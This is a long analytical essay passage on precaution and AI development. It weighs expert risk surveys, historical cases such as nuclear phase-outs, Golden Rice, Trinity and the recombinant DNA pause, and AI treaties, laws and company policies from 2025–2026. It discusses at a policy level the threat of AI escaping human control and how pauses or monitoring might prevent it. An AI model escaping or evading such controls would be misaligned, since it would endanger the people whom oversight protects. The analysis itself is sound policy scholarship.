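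Wording can matter just as much in surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of extinction risk are often around 5%, while an earlier survey gave a total of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a very serious disaster. From such figures, Roussel and colleagues settle on a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races ahead. In the illustrative table, slow development is better than a halt for generation 1 if its chance of failure is below 6.25%. An estimate of 5% therefore favours slow development and one of 15% favours a halt, so the answer can depend on whether an expert was asked about extinction or a wider range of disasters.

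Researchers could learn more by stating the benefit and asking people for the highest risk they would accept. Suppose a superintelligence could give everyone alive a healthy life of 1,400 years, but might kill them all at once. A person who followed maximin would accept no risk, while Bostrom's simplest calculation allows up to 97%. If most people answered 0.1%, it would be hard to argue that they value extra years the way Bostrom's simplest model assumes. If they answered 20%, Häggström's prediction would be wrong.

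Even these answers would need careful interpretation. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die from all causes in fifteen months. These descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but "one in a hundred" sounds small, 80 million deaths sounds horrific, and fifteen months of ordinary deaths sounds almost familiar. Pollsters could give each version to a different group of respondents. If the answers varied widely, governments shouldn't treat any one of them as the public's settled limit.

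### How firm people's choices are, and whether they are right

Weidinger and colleagues tested how firmly players held to their choices by giving them a new field and asking which rule they would choose for another round. In the second study, some players who had chosen to help the worst off learned that the same rule would now leave them without help. Among these players, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among players who had chosen the highest total and now stood to lose from it, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

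Support for the worst off was therefore firmer than support for the highest total, at least among people who had chosen behind the veil. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to the rule. In the experiment by Klaser and colleagues, players could gain by breaking their agreement, and many people who planned to keep to the rule might not do so if they faced the same temptation. Support for halting AI might likewise weaken once people or their relatives needed a treatment that AI could provide.

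Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that experiments can help show which rules are fair, as well as measure support for them. In their view, philosophers have failed to agree about justice because each reasons alone from limited experience, and a group that discusses it impartially can do better. They compared Polish students with North American ones to see whether background explained the choices. The students differed in their views about luck, money and individual achievement, but in the basic version of the experiment 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a guaranteed minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this agreement as evidence that the rule is fair.

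Agreement among people of different backgrounds is some evidence for a rule, because the rule is less likely to be self-interest in disguise. But impartial people can still be mistaken about the facts or share a prejudice, and the students on both sides of the Iron Curtain were young and well educated. Weidinger and colleagues are more cautious, writing that empirical results can inform a debate about which principles are right but can't settle it. Their view seems better, especially for AI, where a group could agree on a sensible rule and still apply it disastrously because it had misjudged the danger.

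People's preferences matter more directly if the objection to AI development is that developers impose a risk without permission. A respondent doesn't have to be right about justice or probability to refuse a risk to her own life. On this view, the 64% is a reason for developers to wait even if some respondents misunderstood the technology. But Americans are only about 4% of the people whose lives are at stake.

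## The historical record of precaution with earlier technologies

Researchers can test both objections to precaution against past decisions. If caution regularly blocks harmless progress, many technologies that governments once restricted should since have proved safe. If delay causes deaths, researchers should be able to estimate how many.

### How often precaution stopped something harmless

The European Environment Agency's editors collected cases in which governments ignored a warning and harm followed. They also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they considered suitable. In 2013 the agency published a review of false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and listed 88 cases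 that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most of the cases came from a few writers on health scares.

Hansen and Tickner classed a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked for this evidence first in the findings of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then in national reviews, and finally in journal studies. The table shows the number of cases in each of their categories.

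| Category | What puts a case there | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The danger existed | Acid rain | 28 |
| Jury still out | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | People worried but no government acted | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity had other dangers | Nuclear power | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
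| False alarm | Both conditions hold | Saccharin | 4 |

Regulators restrained a product in only two of the four false alarms. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that most scientists now think is irrelevant to humans. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s, although irradiation kills bacteria and later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

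In the other two cases the precaution was a large undertaking. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest again. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans, saying that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The expected swine flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others feared distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly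 discussed the idea.

The 4.5% figure (four of 88 cases) does not measure how often precaution goes wrong. The list includes only alleged false alarms, and nobody knows how many precautionary measures governments took in total or how many harmless products companies abandoned without a public argument. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it counts undecided cases in the regulators' favour. If all 32 undecided cases involved harmless activities that governments had restricted, the total would rise to 36, or 41% of the list. Hansen and Tickner concede that their sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number.

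They also suggest that regulators can catch needless precautions quickly. The swine flu programme did end within a year, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000, and the restrictions on irradiated food lasted for many years.

A more serious limitation for the argument about AI is that their definition considers whether a danger was real, but not whether the precaution did more good than harm. A ban that saved ten people from a real danger but killed a hundred others would not count as a false alarm. The review is therefore some evidence against the objection that precaution stops all risky progress, but it hardly tests the objection about what is lost through delay.

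### Deaths after countries closed their reactors

Reactor accidents are a real danger, but people who give up nuclear power still need electricity from somewhere else.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines the effects on 21 large cities, using monthly data from 2007 to 2014. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices. Household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had got 28% of its electricity from nuclear power, but by only 15% in the Chugoku region, where the share had been 3%. The government regulated these prices, so the differences reflected the companies' costs rather than demand.

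An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), sets out the steps linking higher prices to deaths. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour of mild weather. This effect was larger where electricity had become more expensive, presumably because people there heated their homes less. Neidell and colleagues attribute about 320 deaths a year in the cities they studied to the higher prices, or 1,280 over four years. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the estimate for the whole country is more than 4,500 deaths. Neidell and colleagues compare this with about 130 deaths that radiation from the accident may eventually cause and 1,232 deaths that resulted from the evacuation.

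Those two figures add up to 1,362, slightly more than the deaths estimated for the cities. The claim that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident therefore depends on the rest of Japan having the same weather as the big cities and responding to prices and cold in the same way. The effect of prices was also statistically significant only below 0°C, and not between 0°C and 4°C, although people also died from cold in that range.

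*Energy Saving May Kill* instead attributes additional deaths to the government's campaigns to save electricity, especially on extremely hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found little effect from heat. Both explanations may be partly right, but if the campaigns caused many of the deaths, Japan could have closed its reactors and lost fewer lives by exempting old and sick people from its appeals.

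The comparison with Fukushima is also slightly beside the point, because closing the other reactors could only prevent later accidents. At 1,362 deaths per accident, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents like Fukushima in four years to save as many lives as were lost nationwide because of higher prices. Even on the figures for the cities alone, they would have had to prevent nearly one. This strengthens the case against the closures, provided that the estimates of deaths from cold are roughly right and a future accident would not be far worse than Fukushima.

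Neidell and colleagues left out the pollution from burning more fossil fuel, which is the main cost in Germany. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and a machine learning method to estimate the effects of Germany closing more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worth it.

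These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how deadly coal smoke is and how much money a life is worth. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had given a single figure of about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it from deaths. The version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) refers to 1,100 excess deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death.

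The closures can also be judged on deaths alone. If they did cause 1,100 deaths a year, they saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have killed an average of more than 110,000 people per century. Someone who followed maximin could still choose coal, because the worst possible reactor accident might kill more people than coal smoke ever would. But that choice would more likely lead to a steady number of deaths that nobody can trace to a particular power station.

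### Ten years without Golden Rice

Sunstein remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, once standard examples for maximin, now look dated. The same applies to Golden Rice. Scientists added genes to it so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

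Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by not approving Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. They used a pessimistic forecast in which the rice would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life annually. Over the decade, that adds up to 2.04 million years, or about 1.4 million after discounting at 3% a year. Introducing the rice would have required a publicity campaign costing about $16 million and perhaps $125,000 a year for plant breeding.

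They then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, the government can approve the rice now or wait until it learns whether its fears are justified. If *B* is the net benefit without the feared harm, waiting is better when that harm exceeds

*B* × (μ + (1 − *q*)*h*) ÷ (μ + *h*),

where μ is the discount rate, *h* is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and *q* is the chance that the fears prove unfounded. Wesseler and Zilberman use a net benefit of $2.76 billion, an even chance that the fears are unfounded, and an average wait of ten years for an answer. The feared harm then has to exceed $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over the decade.

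Under the formula, governments also have more reason to delay when they expect to learn something soon. With an average wait of one year instead of ten, a feared harm of about $1.4 billion would justify waiting. If no answer would ever arrive, the harm would have to exceed the entire $2.76 billion.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that the rice was ready in 2002. Scientists had made only a prototype in 1999, and breeders later developed versions with much more beta-carotene. The various forms contain 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram, so an early variety might have helped children far less. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that the rice yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Ordinary plant breeding may therefore account for some of the lost decade. Wesseler and Zilberman also infer the government's fears from the fact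 that it did not approve the rice, so their $1.7 billion could reflect fear of health risks, voters or lawsuits.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) still saw no progress. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the precautionary principle. Even if opposition and regulation caused only a quarter of the delay that Wesseler and Zilberman describe, India would still have lost about half a million years of healthy life to them. Most of that loss would have fallen on small children dependent on rice, who were among the worst-off people alive.

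### Whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere

Unlike these technologies, the first atomic bomb briefly seemed as if it might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, another physicist working on the bomb, soon calculated that this was almost certainly impossible.

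Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico. Hot air gains energy from fusion but also loses it as radiation, and the reaction dies out if it loses energy faster than it gains it. They defined a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

Even on assumptions about nitrogen that they called extravagant, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a bomb like the one at Trinity. The margin was much larger at lower temperatures. They added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable.

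A strict follower of maximin would have cancelled the Trinity test. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the worst result of cancelling was probably a longer and bloodier war with Japan, which was still better than the death of everyone on Earth. A calculation showing that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere would not have changed this decision. Arthur Compton, who supervised the early work, came close to this reasoning when he wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But cancelling would have removed the risk only if nobody else tested a bomb, and the Soviet Union did so four years later.

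Compton did not apply the rule strictly. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later objected that there had never been any such chance, because ignition was physically impossible. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in many battles of the war. But Compton's threshold was 30 times the limit of one in 10 million that Price suggests for threats to the species.

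The physicists had a good argument, but even good arguments can contain mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

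Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that estimates of tiny risks should allow for the chance that the underlying calculation is wrong. Suppose a calculation shows that a catastrophe is impossible, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000. That is far too small to rule out every experiment on expected value grounds, but it is a good reason to have independent experts check the work first.

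The Trinity test doesn't satisfy Rawls's condition that probabilities can't be reliably known, because the physicists had reliable knowledge of the danger. They knew which reaction they feared, what it needed to spread and roughly how fast it would lose energy. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a more capable system would escape human control. Trinity is a precedent for dismissing a fear of extinction only when scientists can calculate that it is unfounded.

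### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

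About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with rules that depended on the danger of each experiment. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory but needed stricter containment for riskier work, and they agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment.

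The biologists could end the pause because they had a way to work more safely without knowing the probability of disaster. They bred weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so any that escaped would probably die before spreading, whatever genes they carried. Scientists could also test the danger directly. In the late 1970s American researchers exposed mice to bacteria containing DNA from a cancer virus and found that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. As such results accumulated, the authorities relaxed the rules.

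Conditions for the pause were also unusually favourable. Only a few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on public money, and no industry yet had billions at stake. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference ended it. Biologists lost little by waiting, and in 1978 they produced human insulin in bacteria.

James Watson, who had signed the letter with Berg, later thought the alarm was a mistake. Since researchers have done a great many such experiments without causing an epidemic, most of the original fears might well count as another false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition. The alarm did little harm, though, because the pause was short and the rules that followed allowed most research to continue. Critics also object that scientists largely decided for themselves what risks the public would run, and that the meeting paid little attention to biological weapons.

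Maximin would have favored continuing the pause, because in 1975 nobody could rule out that an altered bacterium would someday cause a deadly epidemic, and containment only made one less likely. The scientists followed something closer to Steel's efficiency requirement, looking for the least burdensome measures that made the danger acceptable. Their experience shows that people can take a frightening possibility seriously without stopping a whole field of research, but only by using a more flexible rule than maximin.

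### What a record kept by survivors leaves out

Humanity has survived the introduction of many dangerous technologies, but this does not show that fears of catastrophe are usually wrong. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any history that people can read will contain no human extinction, however dangerous the technologies were.

Suppose that humanity has developed ten technologies that might have killed everyone. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, and the risks were independent, the chance of surviving all ten was about 90%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 35%. An observer on another planet who saw humanity survive would have only weak evidence for the lower risk, because survival is about 2.6 times as likely on that hypothesis. Because people on Earth could not have observed their own extinction, some philosophers think their survival gives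 them no evidence about the risk. Others think they should reason as the outside observer would.

The record is more informative about smaller disasters, because they leave survivors to record them. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, one might expect some to have killed a tenth of humanity. No technological accident has killed even 1% of humanity. This is a reason to doubt that most new technologies threaten extinction, and so to reject a precautionary rule that treats them all as if they did. It is a weaker reason to feel safe about AI, since a clean record with weak systems may be a poor guide to strong ones.

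Successful precautions also distort the record, because it can be hard to prove afterwards that a disaster would have happened without them. If the 1976 swine flu had been deadly and the vaccine had stopped it early, critics might still have complained about an expensive programme against an epidemic that never came. The record can therefore overstate how often caution was unnecessary, just as it understates the worst that technology can do.

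Most of the harms Hansen and Tickner list developed in ways people could observe and respond to. Doctors could count cancers, and chemists could measure acid in lakes. Governments could then ban a substance or limit emissions, too late for some victims but in time for others. Much of the harm from AI is like this. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, somebody can notice, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it. For such harms, the record supports releasing systems gradually, watching them closely and correcting mistakes, but gives little support to a general halt.

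An AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The same would have been true of the atmospheric ignition feared before the Trinity test, but physicists ruled that out by calculation, and no such calculation exists for AI. The evidence on delay still applies to AI. The children who lacked vitamin A and the people who died in cold homes show that holding back a technology can kill, as the models of delaying AI assume. These cases don't show how many lives AI would save.

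The DNA pause is the most useful precedent, but AI developers can copy only part of it. They can sort their systems by how dangerous they seem, do the riskiest tests in isolation, and stop for a fixed period to answer a particular question. But many more organisations would have to cooperate, with far more money at stake, and a stolen copy of an AI system works as well as the original. Nobody has yet built a highly capable AI system that, like the weakened bacterium, reliably stops working outside the laboratory.

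## Laws, proposals and company decisions on AI since 2025

People who want to restrain AI can now point to a draft treaty, several laws and the decisions of AI companies. Five questions help to compare them: what triggers restraint, who has to prove what, what people must stop doing, what ends the restraint, and how anyone counts the harm done by delay. A government that followed maximin would stop development if there were any possibility of catastrophe, and would allow it again only when somebody proved catastrophe impossible, however large the benefits lost by waiting.

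### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build the technology safely and keep it under control, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

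The Statement gives no probability of disaster, and it puts the burden of proof on people who want to build the technology. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, insists that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether it would work as a ban depends on how much agreement counts as a consensus, which the Statement doesn't specify. Still, the condition is easier to meet than maximin's, because experts can agree that a technology is safe without proving that disaster is impossible.

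The condition about public support is a requirement of consent, much like Häggström's demand that most of the world's population agree first. It is independent of the worst case and would apply even if every scientist were satisfied. The Statement does not specify whose public has to agree, and Americans might accept a risk that Indians reject, or the reverse.

Many of the signatories think people would lose little under a prohibition, because narrower AI tools could still help to cure diseases and improve education. If so, a prohibition comes much closer to meeting Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains they give up. The signatories may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows whether narrow tools could slow ageing, for example, and a system able to do most medical research by itself might already be close to the kind they want to prohibit.

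### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The following month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out how a worldwide prohibition could work. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

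Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The treaty would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

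The coalition would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The treaty would also require owners to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. Unless governments also slowed research, they would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary computers.

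The halt might have to last for decades because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Even a proposed solution would be hard to trust without years of testing. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that allows for a long halt and lets leaders end it early if things go well. They doubt that AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the safety research, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones too dangerous to trust.

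The treaty therefore has no expiry date. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build the technology.

Scher and colleagues base this demanding proposal on the probability of extinction, not on maximin. They argue that a 10% chance is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who followed maximin wouldn't need to know the probability. They also tell leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. If a secret project came close to superintelligence, leaders might have to compare the danger of letting it continue with the danger of ending the treaty and building the technology themselves. Bostrom also worried that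 a pause would drive work into secret projects.

They acknowledge that the treaty gives up some benefits of AI but don't estimate how many people would die without them. As a rough estimate, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 13 years. Suppose that working AI would prevent every death and that a halt would remove the whole 10% risk. Leaving later generations aside, a halt of more than 13 years would then lead to more deaths than it prevented. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold would be about 130 years. A halt of several decades is therefore easy to defend for people who doubt that AI will cure nearly everything, but much harder for people who share Bostrom's hopes.

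The treaty would also create a danger, because its members could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb computing facilities in any country, including one that had never joined. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of AI chips first and could still face attack. Scher and colleagues require any force to be proportionate and to stop once the threat is gone. But an air strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, so a strict follower of maximin could not treat the treaty as a guaranteed 50 in the illustrative table.

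### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Critics doubt that rival states would keep to any such agreement. In September 2025, about a month before the Statement appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with about $53 billion in investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues agree that stopping alone would achieve little, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

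In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues used game theory to ask whether racing is in each state's interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and in a winner-takes-all contest the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*, where *C* measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

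Racing also makes a state more likely to win. When the two are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected result is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*),

compared with 0.5 if both pause. Pausing is better once *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, however, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing pays only when *C* is above about 8.9.

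Both states therefore race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. The illustrative table suggests a *C* of 3, which is in this middle range, because generation 1 could gain 10 or lose 30 from fast development. States with those values would need inspections more than persuasion, because each already wants a mutual pause.

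The next table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to equally capable states in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing pays against a racing rival if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible | 0.8 | 2.2 |

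A promise to share the benefits of AI would make a pause in its development easier to keep, and so would doubt about whether anyone can win the race to build it.

A large gap between the states can undermine a pause even when both fear catastrophe. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Pausing would lose it so little that it would pause even if its rival raced, as long as *C* was above 1.4. The weaker state, which is unlikely to win otherwise, would keep racing unless *C* was above about 3.6. If *C* were 3, the leader would therefore pause while the weaker state tried to overtake it.

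In the model, a "pause" by both states still ends with one of them building superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe and no deaths from delay. A real halt lasting decades would guarantee neither, so the model shows at most that states might agree to build the technology carefully. It also leaves out other countries and domestic politics, and treats the race as a single decision. Roussel and colleagues note that the work has not been peer reviewed.

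Druzin and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cite President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as part of the evidence. But Trump revoked that order, as they point out, so the trend is less clear than it looks.

The states in this model maximise expected value. A state that followed maximin would pause if it were certain its rival would pause too. If the rival might race, maximin would again produce a tie.

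### Precaution as a legal duty

A new treaty may be unnecessary if international law already requires governments to act. Druzin and colleagues argue that it does, based partly on rulings about other dangers. In a case on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues think the alarm among AI experts meets this standard.

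It is uncertain whether the standard applies to AI. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Courts have since relied on it more often, mainly in environmental cases. A court could extend it to AI, but the rulings do not establish that states already have the duty.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove their systems are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information. They admit that this reading of the precautionary principle doesn't yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

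On a weaker reading, the precautionary principle permits governments to restrict AI but doesn't require them to. Even this reading could help a government defend limits on AI imports against a complaint under trade law. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges allowed states to rely on a respected minority of scientists. The organisation's food safety rules also let governments act provisionally when evidence is insufficient, which suggests that governments should treat restrictions on AI as temporary and review them as they learn more.

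Human rights law offers a way to bring a case, because courts and committees already hear complaints about the right to life. Druzin and colleagues argue that no scientific or military aim could be proportionate to human extinction. That is surely true, but a government that licenses an AI project allows some chance of extinction, and the argument needs a further step to show that a very small chance is also disproportionate.

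Their duty allows only limited consideration of costs. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, and a cost-effectiveness test is a way to find the cheapest means of reaching a given goal. Cost-benefit analysis also covers whether the goal is worth its cost. On this reading, a government couldn't refuse to act merely because it expected AI's benefits to exceed the danger, but it could choose compulsory testing over a halt if testing gave enough protection.

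The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues cite as an opponent, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. This is good advice if they will learn enough before AI becomes dangerous, but nobody can guarantee that, and a law takes years to pass.

### Laws that grade and weigh risks

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a regulator who ignored probability would depart from the Act's definition. The Act's rules become stricter as the risk rises, from light duties to a ban on a few uses the Union considers unacceptable.

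Since August 2025 the Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause large-scale harm. This threshold is ten times the level at which the draft treaty would forbid training. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may also try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose this risk. It doesn't need permission to train or release the model, although the Commission can later require it to withdraw it.

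Druzin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't directly address extinction. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 partly addresses this objection. Companies that sign it agree to assess the danger of losing control of a model, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They largely decide for themselves what counts as acceptable, and they assess one model at a time, so the code doesn't solve Vredenburgh's problem of risks that add up over many releases.

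American agencies count the harm done by delay more explicitly. In Circular A-4, the White House budget office tells them how to compare the benefits and costs of proposed regulations. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version.

Before either change, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adapting the circular to risks that could kill tens of millions of people or more. He considers the precautionary principle unjustified for such risks and too vague to guide a decision. Like Friedman, he argues that officials who deny knowing a probability still act as if they had one when they choose a policy. Sunstein's reply to Friedman also applies to this argument.

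Phillips-Robins is more convincing on what agencies should do. He wants them to estimate costs and benefits in numbers but also explain their reasoning in words, because a calculation based on a tiny probability of an enormous loss is unreliable. They would not be allowed to ignore a danger just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold, and they would have to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field.

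The 2003 circular already lets agencies partly work around missing probabilities with a break-even analysis, which calculates how large an uncertain benefit must be to justify a rule's cost. Suppose again that Americans will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. A safety rule that cost $34 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000. A halt that cost the country $10 trillion in lost benefits would have to lower that chance by about 0.3 percentage points.

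Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could therefore justify even a very expensive halt if officials believed it would reduce the risk by that much. They would also have to count the people AI could have cured, whom maximin leaves out. But the circular covers only regulations that agencies propose. Congress, the president's treaty negotiators and AI companies can make decisions about AI without doing this calculation.

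### What companies did in 2026

AI companies set many of their own limits and can change them quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has a reasonable argument behind it, since people may be no safer if one company stops while equally capable rivals continue. The model of rival states partly supports this argument, because a state far ahead of its rival has reason to pause at a much lower value of *C* than one that is level with it. But several companies are nearly level at the front of the field, so the exception could cover most real situations, and if each company waits until it has a clear lead, none may ever pause.

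OpenAI acted on weaker evidence of danger in August 2026. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that its new model, Astra, had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet stricter controls. This follows the logic of the Wingspread principle, because the company treated the model as dangerous until somebody could show otherwise. But OpenAI began releasing Astra in September without proof that it was safe, and limited its use for advanced cyber work. The company went ahead because its controls had improved, even though the danger remained.

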